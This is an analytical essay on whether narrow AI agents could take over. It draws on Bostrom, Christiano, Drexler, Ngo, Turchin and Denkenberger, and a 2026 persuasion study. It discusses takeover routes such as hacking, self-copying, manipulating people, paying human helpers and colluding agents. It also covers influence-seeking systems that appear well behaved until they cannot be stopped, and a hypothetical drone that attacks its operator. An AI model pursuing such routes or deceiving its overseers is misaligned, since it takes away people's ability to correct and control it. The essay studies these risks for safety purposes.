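An agent that starts with one strong skill might use it to get the rest. Bostrom makes this claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI system trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the list and what each one would be for. Several of the abilities also appear in the work discussed above:

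| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Who else lists something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Critch and Krueger, in part |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | Carlsmith |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Carlsmith, Critch and Krueger, Vermeer |
| Hacking | Escaping control; stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Carlsmith |
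| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Carlsmith, Critch and Krueger |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Carlsmith, in part |

Only social manipulation appears on all four lists.

Bostrom means that these abilities must be superior to those of other agents. A program that could break into any network defended by people might lose its advantage once the defenders had similar programs. Carlsmith similarly says that the tasks that bring power can change as society and technology change.

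**AI research** is the most direct way for an agent to gain the abilities it lacks. The guide gives the example of a system that uses its skill at AI research to build its own social skills. Such a system would still need computers and data to run experiments, and either permission to use them or a way to use them without permission. It could improve itself or build a separate system, but a separate system might not want what its maker wants, which is a problem human developers also face.

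How well self-improvement works depends partly on what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable on a single dimension. An agent that raises its own intelligence will get better at everything if intelligence is a single quantity. But if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, the agent will have to acquire them one at a time, and skill at designing AI systems may not supply the data or practice that persuasion requires.

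Either way, an agent that started out narrow would be general by the time it took over. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. An agent that did AI research and could give itself any skill it lacked would at first perform only a narrow range of tasks, but it would already have a very general ability to learn.

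**Persuasion** could let an agent use other people's abilities while remaining narrow itself, much as a political leader can command an army without being able to fly a plane. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggests that an AI system that was superhuman at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. The researchers could do the programming, and other followers could supply money, buildings and legal advice. But the agent would have to know whom to persuade and what to ask them for, and be able to tell whether they had done it. Its followers might also change their minds.

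**Making money** would allow an agent to hire people instead of winning them over. The same participant thinks that a lot of money plus roughly human social skills would probably be enough to get researchers' help, and that either hacking or economic productivity could provide the money. Even on this view, money alone isn't enough. The trading program in the earlier examples can use its firm's money only to place more trades. To hire anybody, it would have to find candidates, communicate with them, judge what it was buying, and move funds out of the account without the firm's accountants noticing.

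**Hacking** mostly gives an agent affordances. Breaking into a power station, for instance, would not teach the agent how to run one. The agent might steal computing power and copy itself to other machines, which would make it harder to switch off. It could also steal money, but it would then have the same trouble spending it as the trader. People can disconnect and rebuild machines, so the agent would be racing the people repairing the damage. Hacking therefore looks like the easiest way for a narrow agent to gain a major strategic advantage, but a less promising way to gain lasting control.

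An agent could not easily use any of these skills to acquire strategic ability. Even to hire a strategist, it would first have to recognise that it lacks this ability and that having it would help, which takes much of the strategic awareness that a narrow agent is unlikely to have. A human ally might volunteer to tell the hacking program which networks to attack and what to demand afterwards. But the ally would then be making the most consequential decisions, and the result would be a human seizing power with an AI tool.

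An agent that already understands its situation could plausibly use one ability to get the others a takeover needs. This is much less plausible for an agent that has only the one skill. Several narrow systems might supply each other's missing abilities, but they would need some way to work together.

### How persuasive current systems are

Persuasion is on every list, so it matters how good AI systems are at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants instead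 chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debating champions, and most of them could win up to £1,000 for doing well. The AI systems beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
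| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |

The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with the non-political chat, so the AI systems moved them by about 12.9. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

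Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them how their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took 95 seconds.

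In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

All of the AI persuaders were general-purpose language models, such as Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so the experiments don't show that a system that could only persuade would be equally strong. The AI probably succeeded because it made many checkable factual claims. Across the different groups, persuaders who made more of these claims changed more minds, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Making that many claims about any issue that comes up requires some knowledge of a great many subjects, so a system without that breadth might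 be less persuasive.

However, a narrow persuader that knew little might still persuade people by inventing facts. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. Inventing facts would be riskier with a skilled engineer or a bank's security staff, who could check them.

Changing someone's opinion is also very different from getting them to help with a takeover. The participants had agreed to join a paid online study, and the fundraisers asked them for at most a pound that they had just received. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had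 fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

An agent that needed people to stay loyal for years would therefore probably have to keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Unlike a human agitator, an AI system can hold a very large number of conversations at once, but it still has to reach its audience, and platforms may block it.

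### Can developers build strong narrow agents?

If the AI systems best at hacking and persuasion are all general, a takeover by a strong narrow agent may be impossible because nobody can make one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are fairly competent in every domain. For example, the best systems for mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Michaud and colleagues investigated whether this breadth is necessary.

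Researchers invented a simple task for neural networks, the kind of program that underlies most current AI. Each example is a string of ones and zeros. A few control bits at the front indicate which of the 64 bits after them matter. In each of four simple subtasks, the network has to determine whether a different set of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In the composite subtask, it has to do this for all 16 bits together.

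Of the 40 networks trained on the simple subtasks as well as the composite one, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained only on the composite subtask learned it.

Learning the simple subtasks makes the 16-bit task easier because the total number of ones is odd exactly when an odd number of the four groups contain an odd number of ones. A network that has learned the subtasks only has to combine four answers, while one that hasn't must find all 16 relevant bits at once. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

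So a network may fail to learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone, but succeed when it also trains on simpler skills that the narrow one depends on. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars don't need to train on large collections of text. Persuasion seems more likely than driving to depend on many other skills, since a persuader has to understand language, the subject and the listener. But the experiment doesn't show which real skills need this broader training.

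Another way to make a narrow system is to train a general one and cut it down. *Pruning* removes parts of a network, such as individual neurons, usually followed by some retraining to repair the damage. *Distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the larger one. Michaud and colleagues applied both methods to language models to get a small model that predicts Python code well. Pruning needed much less data than distillation to reach the same performance at a given size, and it also beat training a small model from scratch.

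However, pruning a network doesn't reliably remove only the unwanted skills. In another test, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of odd-or-even subtasks, then tried to keep one skill and delete the other. After pruning as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, they could often recover part of the other with a little retraining. Adding a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero fixed this in the small networks. In the language model, removing parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Python isn't all in one place.

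Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what else their pruned language models could still do, which would be the most important thing to know if the skill were dangerous. A hacking agent cut down from a general model might keep some of the original's knowledge of people and organisations, or regain it with a little further training, in which case its developers would be relying on limits it didn't have.

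Whether a narrow system can be as strong as a general one may depend on how general systems work. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model's apparent generality comes from many separate, task-specific mechanisms, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be impossible to make the model narrower without making it weaker.

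### What developers have reason to build

Even if strong narrow agents are possible, developers may not find them worth building. One reason to build them is cost, since a coding assistant doesn't need most of what a general model knows and a smaller network is cheaper to run. Carlsmith adds that specialisation helps in many kinds of work, as it does for factory workers, and that specialised systems may need less planning and strategic awareness. Tasks such as translation and classifying proteins don't seem to need either. Developers would have another reason to build narrow agents if customers and governments came to fear broad ones.

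A company with a general model can use it for thousands of different jobs without training a new system for each. Carlsmith thinks that little training data may exist for most useful tasks, in which case the cheapest way to automate them could be to build a system that understands the world broadly and can learn a new job from a few examples. A system running a business or a military campaign would also benefit from understanding the people involved and recognising the available ways to exert power. Carlsmith regards the usefulness of such understanding as the strongest reason to expect agents with strategic awareness.

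He is cautious about how far the argument goes. People have often claimed that AI systems would need a capability because humans use it for the task, and he thinks these claims have a poor record. For example, self-driving cars manage without a rich understanding of what is going on, which one might have expected driving to require. Some tasks that seem to demand general intelligence today may also turn out not to need it.

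The arguments for specialisation seem strongest for stable tasks with plenty of data, such as driving, trading or balancing an electricity grid. They seem weaker for research, persuasion and strategy, which bring more power but also draw on knowledge of many subjects. Hacking may be the main exception. A program can often check whether a break-in has worked, so developers could generate almost unlimited practice for a specialised agent. Yet hacking a well-defended organisation often involves deceiving its staff, so the agent would often need some skill at deception too.

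## Which takeover scenarios involve narrow agents?

None of the seven takeover scenarios that Clarke and Martin compared in 2021 involves a narrow agent. Two of the seven come from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay in two parts. The scenarios differ in how suddenly AI improves, how many systems end up in charge, what those systems pursue, and when people lose the chance to recover:

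| Scenario | AI progress | Systems in charge | What they pursue | When people can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Sudden | One | A badly specified or arbitrary goal | After it has rapidly improved itself |
| Flash Economy | Sudden | Several | Production in their own industries | By the second year |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Gradual | Many | Easily measured goals | No clear moment |
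| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Gradual | Many | Arbitrary goals that lead them to seek influence | During a crisis, such as a war |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Making the world look good to human judges | Sooner than in Part I |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Economic output | Sooner still |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Varies | When one system pulls far ahead of its rivals |

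In the single-superintelligence scenario, the classic one from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a misaligned agent quickly becomes better than people at every task, in a world otherwise much like today's. Soon nobody can stop it. A narrow agent fits this scenario poorly, because the takeover depends on the agent being better than people at everything.

Christiano's scenarios are a better test of whether takeover requires general AI, because the systems in them do ordinary jobs such as policing and running companies.

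### What failure looks like

Part I starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. But trial and error isn't a reliable way to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, police can count reported crimes much more easily than crimes they have prevented.

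Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with the goals that people can measure. Christiano expects control to slip away roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they really want, such as profit or a low number of complaints.
2. The systems eventually find ways to improve the numbers that don't help anyone. Companies manipulate customers and capture regulators, while law enforcement hides its failures and suppresses complaints.
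3. People notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. This works for a while.
4. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning about it. They use trial and error for the repairs as well, which again means pursuing something measurable.
5. Large attempts at reform meet opposition from the AI systems already in place.
6. People lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

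There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because they would have no alternative to the AI systems, the systems could clearly stop them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" by then would be an AI system that didn't want the changes undone.

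Part II describes how training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI systems by searching through many ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Once the search includes systems that understand the world well, some of them may want influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such a system would score well, because doing what its developers reward is a good way to gain influence.

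Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals could lead a system to do so, which makes it more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks responsibility. At first these systems are useful and cause only occasional trouble. For example, an automated company might disappear with its money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when people try to decommission it.

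In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. The systems then have less reason to behave. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a few failures, which disrupt other systems. Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary disaster mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. He also describes a nonviolent version, in which military leaders give an order and discover that nobody carries it out.

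### Why people thought Part I was about narrow AI

Clarke says many readers, including himself and the researcher Richard Ngo, took Part I to describe systems that were narrow, non-agentic or both. In his summary, Ngo referred to "narrow, non-agentic AIs" trained on easily measured targets. Christiano replied that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency, and Ngo added a correction.

The mistake is understandable because Part I describes "new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error" and "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", which could easily mean many specialised programs, each improving one number. Christiano mentions systems with "a detailed understanding of the world" only in Part II, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the systems in Part I lack that understanding.

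When Ngo asked, Christiano said that they do. The developers are the ones relying on trial and error, because they don't understand how their systems work and have to select them by testing their behavior. A system selected this way may still understand its own situation very well.

The two parts differ in how the goals a system learns in training carry over to new situations. Suppose developers reward a policing system when reported crime falls. In Part I, the system learns the goal of keeping reported crime low and pursues it in situations its training never covered, including by suppressing complaints. In Part II, it learns a different goal, such as staying switched on, and keeps reported crime low only as long as doing so serves that goal. Christiano expects real systems to show a mixture of the two.

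The misreading makes it harder to know what other researchers believe about narrow AI. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various causes were. On average they gave 18% to Part I, and 16% each to Part II and a single superintelligence. If some of them also thought Part I was about narrow systems, part of that 18% is for a scenario Christiano did not describe.

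Christiano has conceded that Part I is also misleading about robot armies. A commenter complained that readers, including a Vox journalist, thought the scenario didn't involve any. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to act.

### What happens if the systems are narrow

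Christiano's scenarios might also work with narrow agents, though he didn't have them in mind. Suppose a police force uses a narrow agent to send out patrols and handle complaints, and its developers have trained it to reduce reported crime. It does this very well but has no knowledge of politics, journalism or its own hardware. Suppose also that a supermarket chain uses a narrow agent to maximise profit by setting prices and designing the online checkout.

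Both agents fit the beginning of Part I. The policing agent might try a longer complaint form and find that fewer people finish it, so reported crime falls. It doesn't have to represent that the crimes are still happening. The pricing agent might find that adding a fee on the last page makes more money, without having any concept of deceiving a customer. These behaviors are habits, like the grid agent's button-pressing.

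The agents would struggle to hide what they are doing. A yearly survey of crime victims would show that crime hadn't fallen. To prevent this, the policing agent would have to know the survey existed and find a way to influence the people who run it or answer it. Ngo raised a similar objection when he still thought Part I was about narrow systems. He asked how a law enforcement system could stop surveys and studies from exposing its failures, and argued that a system capable of this would be more like a misaligned general agent. He also doubted that developers could train systems on consequences that take months to appear.

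Christiano answered the point about time by suggesting that planning might extend naturally to longer periods. A system that has learned to combine hourly plans into daily ones, and daily plans into weekly ones, might go on to plan for months and years. A narrow agent could do this too, but only within its own domain. For example, a policing agent that could schedule patrols for the next ten years would still have no information about the survey.

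The ways an AI system for law enforcement could reduce crime depend on how broad its abilities are. In a comment on Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Donald Hobson sees no sharp line for such a system between education programmes, reducing lead pollution, and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains, all of which might reduce crime. That seems right for a system that understands education, chemistry and neuroscience. But the narrow policing agent can only move patrols and change forms, so it can't do any of these.

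Part I then fails completely at the stage where the AI systems oppose reform. If the chief of police decides to reward the agent for something else, the agent won't resist, because it has no representation of the chief. People might resist the change instead. The chief may like the flattering numbers, for example, or the force may have dismissed everyone who knew how to organise patrols by hand. This could keep a bad system running for years. But the force wouldn't have lost control to the agent, because people would still be choosing to keep it and could change their minds if they were willing to pay for the change.

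Another difficulty is that the supermarket's pricing agent doesn't run the whole company. The companies in Part I capture regulators and practise extortion, which takes some knowledge of law, politics and negotiation. A pricing agent with all of these skills would no longer be narrow. Running a company may therefore be too varied a job for a narrow agent.

Part II's scenario fails at an earlier step when the agents are narrow. Its influence-seeking systems do well in training because they understand that pleasing their developers now will bring them influence later, which neither of the narrow agents can understand. The policing agent could still acquire a habit of requesting more patrol cars, but it would follow the habit whenever the conditions were right, including during testing. It couldn't wait until its developers could no longer respond, as the systems in Part II do.

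The disaster in Part II, however, could easily happen with narrow systems. They may even make it more likely, since they tend to perform badly when circumstances change. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off the phones in a large city. The policing agent stops receiving complaints, so it withdraws its patrols as if crime had fallen. Frightened people stockpile food, and the pricing agent doubles its prices in response to the demand. Together, the agents make the emergency worse by doing what they learned to do.

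Narrow agents can't produce the aftermath Christiano describes. When the phones came back, people would find two misbehaving programs that did nothing to protect themselves. In the version without violence, a narrow military system might fail to carry out an order because of a fault, but it wouldn't obstruct the officers who came to find out why. In both cases, narrow agents can do a lot of harm but can't hold on to power when people try to take it back.

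### Catastrophes from narrow AI

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the most systematic list of disasters that narrow AI might cause. It sorts several dozen scenarios by whose agency causes the disaster and by whether the AI is narrow, "young" (somewhat more capable than people) or "mature" (having already taken over the world). It defines a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, whether or not an AI system ends up in charge of anything.

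Although they accept that narrow systems such as self-driving cars have some agency, they attribute most of the narrow-AI disasters to people. Their classification has separate columns for AI that has the wrong goals and AI that misinterprets human values, and both columns are empty at the narrow level. The first entries appear when a young AI turns against its creators. Four of the scenarios involving narrower systems are closest to takeover. Turchin and Denkenberger supply the actors, goals and routes, while the last two columns are inferences from what they describe:

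| Actor | Goal | Route | Point of no return | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer virus with some AI, which a state or criminal releases | Maximum damage | Finds software flaws, writes convincing emails and adapts to many kinds of hardware | It has spread to most critical systems before people can switch them off | It must reach nearly everything at about the same time |
| Ransomware that holds its own money | More money | Pays people to install it and to add new abilities | Paid helpers spread it faster than others can remove it | It must be able to tell whether the work is any good |
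| An army of robots | Whatever its orders specify | Attacks people after a mistaken command | Nobody can recall the robots | The robots need fuel, repairs and ammunition |
| The secret service of a nuclear power, with narrow AI as its adviser | The state's own aims | Uses the AI to play world politics like a board game | Other states can no longer resist | People are still choosing the aims |

Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus affecting only one type of target, such as aircraft or home robots, would not cause extinction. They are more worried about many viruses at once, or one virus that could infect almost every computer. They expect antivirus companies to have time to prepare if such viruses appear gradually.

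The ransomware is the most interesting of the four because it most clearly seeks influence for itself. It also avoids some of the trading program's difficulty in hiring people, because it can pay a fixed sum for each newly infected computer, which requires counting computers but not interviewing anyone.

Paying for new abilities is harder, because somebody could sell the ransomware useless code or code that steals its money. It might guard against this by testing each change on a few computers and keeping those that brought in more ransom. It could then improve for years without understanding programming or the people it paid.

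However, it is difficult to see how this would lead to control over the future. The ransomware would collect more and more money and infected machines, but would use them only to get more. A hospital that had to pay it every month would still make its own decisions about everything else. Governments could also go after the people who were taking its money.

### The drone that attacked its operator

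The best-known story about a narrow agent turning on people comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in 2023. According to the society's summary of the talk, quoted in Willison (2023), a drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it attacked the operator for preventing this. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Hamilton added that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

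No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that the society added a notice on 2 June in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation.

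The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but we can still ask whether it is consistent. The drone needs permission to fire at a missile site but apparently not at its operator. If it can fire without permission, it could ignore the refusals. The story is consistent only if refusals affect the drone's score but don't lock its weapons.

Suppose the drone finds ten sites, and the operator would refuse permission for three of them. It earns 10 points for each site it destroys, but loses 20 points if the operator has refused permission for that site. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. One adds a penalty of 50 points for killing the operator. The other goes back to the original rule, except that a site earns points only if the operator has explicitly approved it:

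| What the drone does | Original rule | Penalty for killing the operator | Explicit approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Destroys all ten sites despite the refusals | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kills the operator first, then destroys all ten | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the original rule, the drone does best by attacking before the operator can refuse anything. The penalty makes killing the operator a bad plan, but the drone can get the same 100 points by destroying the tower, as in Hamilton's story. Requiring explicit approval removes the incentive for both attacks, because silence no longer counts as permission. But the drone might still gain by tricking the operator into approving more sites.

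The drone must also be able to discover these plans. If a targeting program receives only "yes" or "no" for each site, nothing in its input links that answer to the operator or the tower. It could learn to attack them by trial and error, but only if the simulation included them as things it could destroy. Without such practice, the drone would need to know quite a lot about how armies work to make the connection.

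Even if everything went as Hamilton described, the result would not be a takeover. The operator could not stop the drone once it cut the link between them, but the drone could keep attacking only until it ran out of fuel or missiles. Its objective is to destroy missile sites, and it has no plan beyond that.

### A narrow route to takeover

In TakeoverBench's scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, the AI relies on communication, social engineering and long-term planning, so it may be less narrow than the title suggests. TakeoverBench lists the dangerous capabilities that takeover scenarios would require, and claims only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have those capabilities. It presents this scenario as one possibility among many.

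This scenario involves a narrow route to takeover, not necessarily a narrow agent. Long-term planning would be the weakest step for a narrow agent, because an agent can be skilled at persuasion without knowing whom to persuade or what to ask of them.

In a follow-up to their comparison, Clarke and Martin devised new scenarios by changing the assumptions of the original seven. One of these comes closer to a real narrow-agent takeover. It assumes the world is very easy to take over. The agent that takes over is not much more capable than its rivals, but it has "a single good trick", which it uses to subvert both people and other AI systems. The trick might be exceptional skill at manipulation, a particular deadly technology or an ability to break into computers.

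The sketch is only a paragraph long. Clarke and Martin don't specify the agent's goal, how it discovers the trick or how it governs afterwards. The point of no return would presumably come when the agent had subverted everyone who could stop it.

The scenario's main assumption, which is stated explicitly, is that human society has some unique vulnerability that a narrow system can exploit. This is also its weakest step. The scenario takes place in a world full of advanced AI systems, many of them presumably working for governments and companies that would want to know about such a vulnerability. The narrow agent would have to find it before any of them did, or exploit it before they could repair it. It would then have to turn the power to do damage into lasting control, the same problem as in the continental blackout.

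None of these scenarios covers the whole path from a narrow agent's original task to control of the future. The ransomware has a believable reason to gain influence but no use for that influence. The agent with one good trick gains control, but the scenario doesn't include a reason for it to want control.

In another of Clarke and Martin's new scenarios, narrow agents make it easier for later systems to take over, without doing so themselves. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. The disasters compound until society is too damaged to correct its AI systems, even though the corrections might have been fairly easy. More advanced systems can then take control with less ability than they would have needed against a healthy society. The narrow agents only have to do enough damage before people switch them off,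 and they don't need to understand politics, hide their intentions or hold on to power.

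## Could many narrow systems take control together?

A narrow agent lacks most of the abilities a takeover needs, but a large collection of narrow systems could have all of them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed account of such a collection. Drexler thinks advanced AI could take this form and that this would be mostly good.

### A world of services

Drexler's basic unit is the service, a task that a system performs for a client, such as translation, image recognition or internet search. Each service is limited in scope and uses limited computing power and time. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. If a collection can keep adding services as people need them, it can eventually do anything a general system could, though no single service has to be general. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

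Drexler gives the example of cancer research, which consists of many different jobs, such as modelling cells, designing experiments and choosing between proposals. He thinks developers would automate these jobs separately, and that physicians, regulators and patients would still have to approve what happened to people. He thinks nobody would develop the kind of system in the familiar story where somebody tells a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on.

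Drexler thinks such a world would be safer for several reasons. One is that a system with a short, limited task gains little from surviving or acquiring resources. Seizing a data centre, for example, would only get in the way of translating a text. He also argues that training a system hard for one task tends to remove its other abilities, especially if developers penalise it for using extra computing power. Similarly, a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because carrying them would slow it down.

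Developers can also freeze a trained service and test it before release. They can have several systems propose solutions while others look for faults. People can keep the big decisions for themselves. Drexler accepts that machines will make decisions that depend on speed, such as when to fire a defensive missile. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that could make an excellent one could instead offer people a set of excellent options.

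Some of these services have broad competence despite their narrow goals. Drexler's ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, since all of them help with translation. He considers it safe because its task ends with the translated text. His argument therefore gives less reassurance about agents with long-running tasks, even if their competence is narrow.

Drexler acknowledges that services could help criminals, or help somebody build a dangerous general agent. He also warns that services might interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and he calls for more research on how to avoid this.

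### Would the services stay separate?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees that AI services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

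One difficulty is that many tasks are hard to split between separate systems. When Ngo was writing about Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Developers could let a system learn its own internal divisions, but then they wouldn't know what each part was for, and the safety advantages would disappear, just as having a brain divided into lobes doesn't make people safe.

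Different jobs also require many of the same abilities. Ngo thinks it would often be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly, than to keep training separate services.

Even if developers built separate services, something would have to choose which ones to use and check that a complicated plan was working. Ngo points out that this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to plan over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them, which would be a takeover by a general agent with narrow tools. Ngo guesses Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself consist of limited services, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

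Ngo also doubts that people would keep making the important decisions. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice costs money and slows the company down, so the company might let the system act directly, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

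Drexler's reply about strategy seems most convincing for people who answer to nobody. A president has little reason to give up power to get slightly better decisions. The head of a small company competing on price is less able to refuse, because investors can replace anyone who insists on approving every decision.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revised his view in light of large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concedes that this significantly weakens his argument that general agents would be harder to build, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He still thinks dividing work among task-focused agents would be safer than building one powerful agent, but he expects people to build general agents anyway.

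A company that appears to use twenty narrow agents may be using one general model in twenty narrow jobs. If those agents colluded, that would be evidence about how systems with narrow goals behave, but not about systems with narrow abilities.

### What collusion requires

Without an overseer, the systems would have to find another way to work together. Bengio and colleagues, who see narrowing as one way to make agents safer, also warn that narrow AIs could collude. Restricting each agent doesn't necessarily limit what a group of them can do.

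To collude, the agents need goals that are compatible for at least as long as they cooperate. They also need to be able to adjust to one another. They might do this by exchanging messages, but it can be enough for each agent to observe what the others do and be rewarded for responding to it. A takeover would also require complementary abilities, because a thousand copies of a chess program can still only play chess.

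Suppose a criminal company owns one agent that breaks into computers and another that writes messages asking people for money. If the company rewards each agent only for its own work, neither gains by helping the other. But if it rewards both for increasing its total income and lets them share a database, the hacking agent might learn to copy customer records into the database, because income rises when it does. The messaging agent might learn to use those records to write more convincing messages. This could happen even if neither agent had any information about the other.

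Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. He had in mind highly capable systems that might deceive people by agreeing on a false answer, but most of the list applies to simpler agents as well:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| The plan works even if some don't cooperate | The plan fails unless all cooperate |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories or opposed goals |
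| They make repeated decisions that all can observe | They make single decisions, mostly out of sight |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They don't know much about one another's circumstances |

He thinks collusion is fragile because developers can usually arrange the conditions in the right-hand column. This is reasonable if one organisation designs the whole collection. In a market, though, nobody decides how many rival systems there will be or how similar they are, and many prices have to be public.

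### Pricing algorithms

Pricing algorithms offer the best evidence about collusion between narrow agents. In a simple case, two petrol stations each choose a high or low price every day. Each earns 10 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it attracts most of the drivers and earns 15, while the other earns 2.

On a single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But suppose each responds to being undercut by charging the low price from then on. If a station values each day's earnings at δ times the previous day's, keeping the price high for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 129. When δ is 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21. The high price is better whenever δ is above 5/9,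 or about 0.56. Making the agents more short-sighted would therefore make this kind of cooperation less stable.

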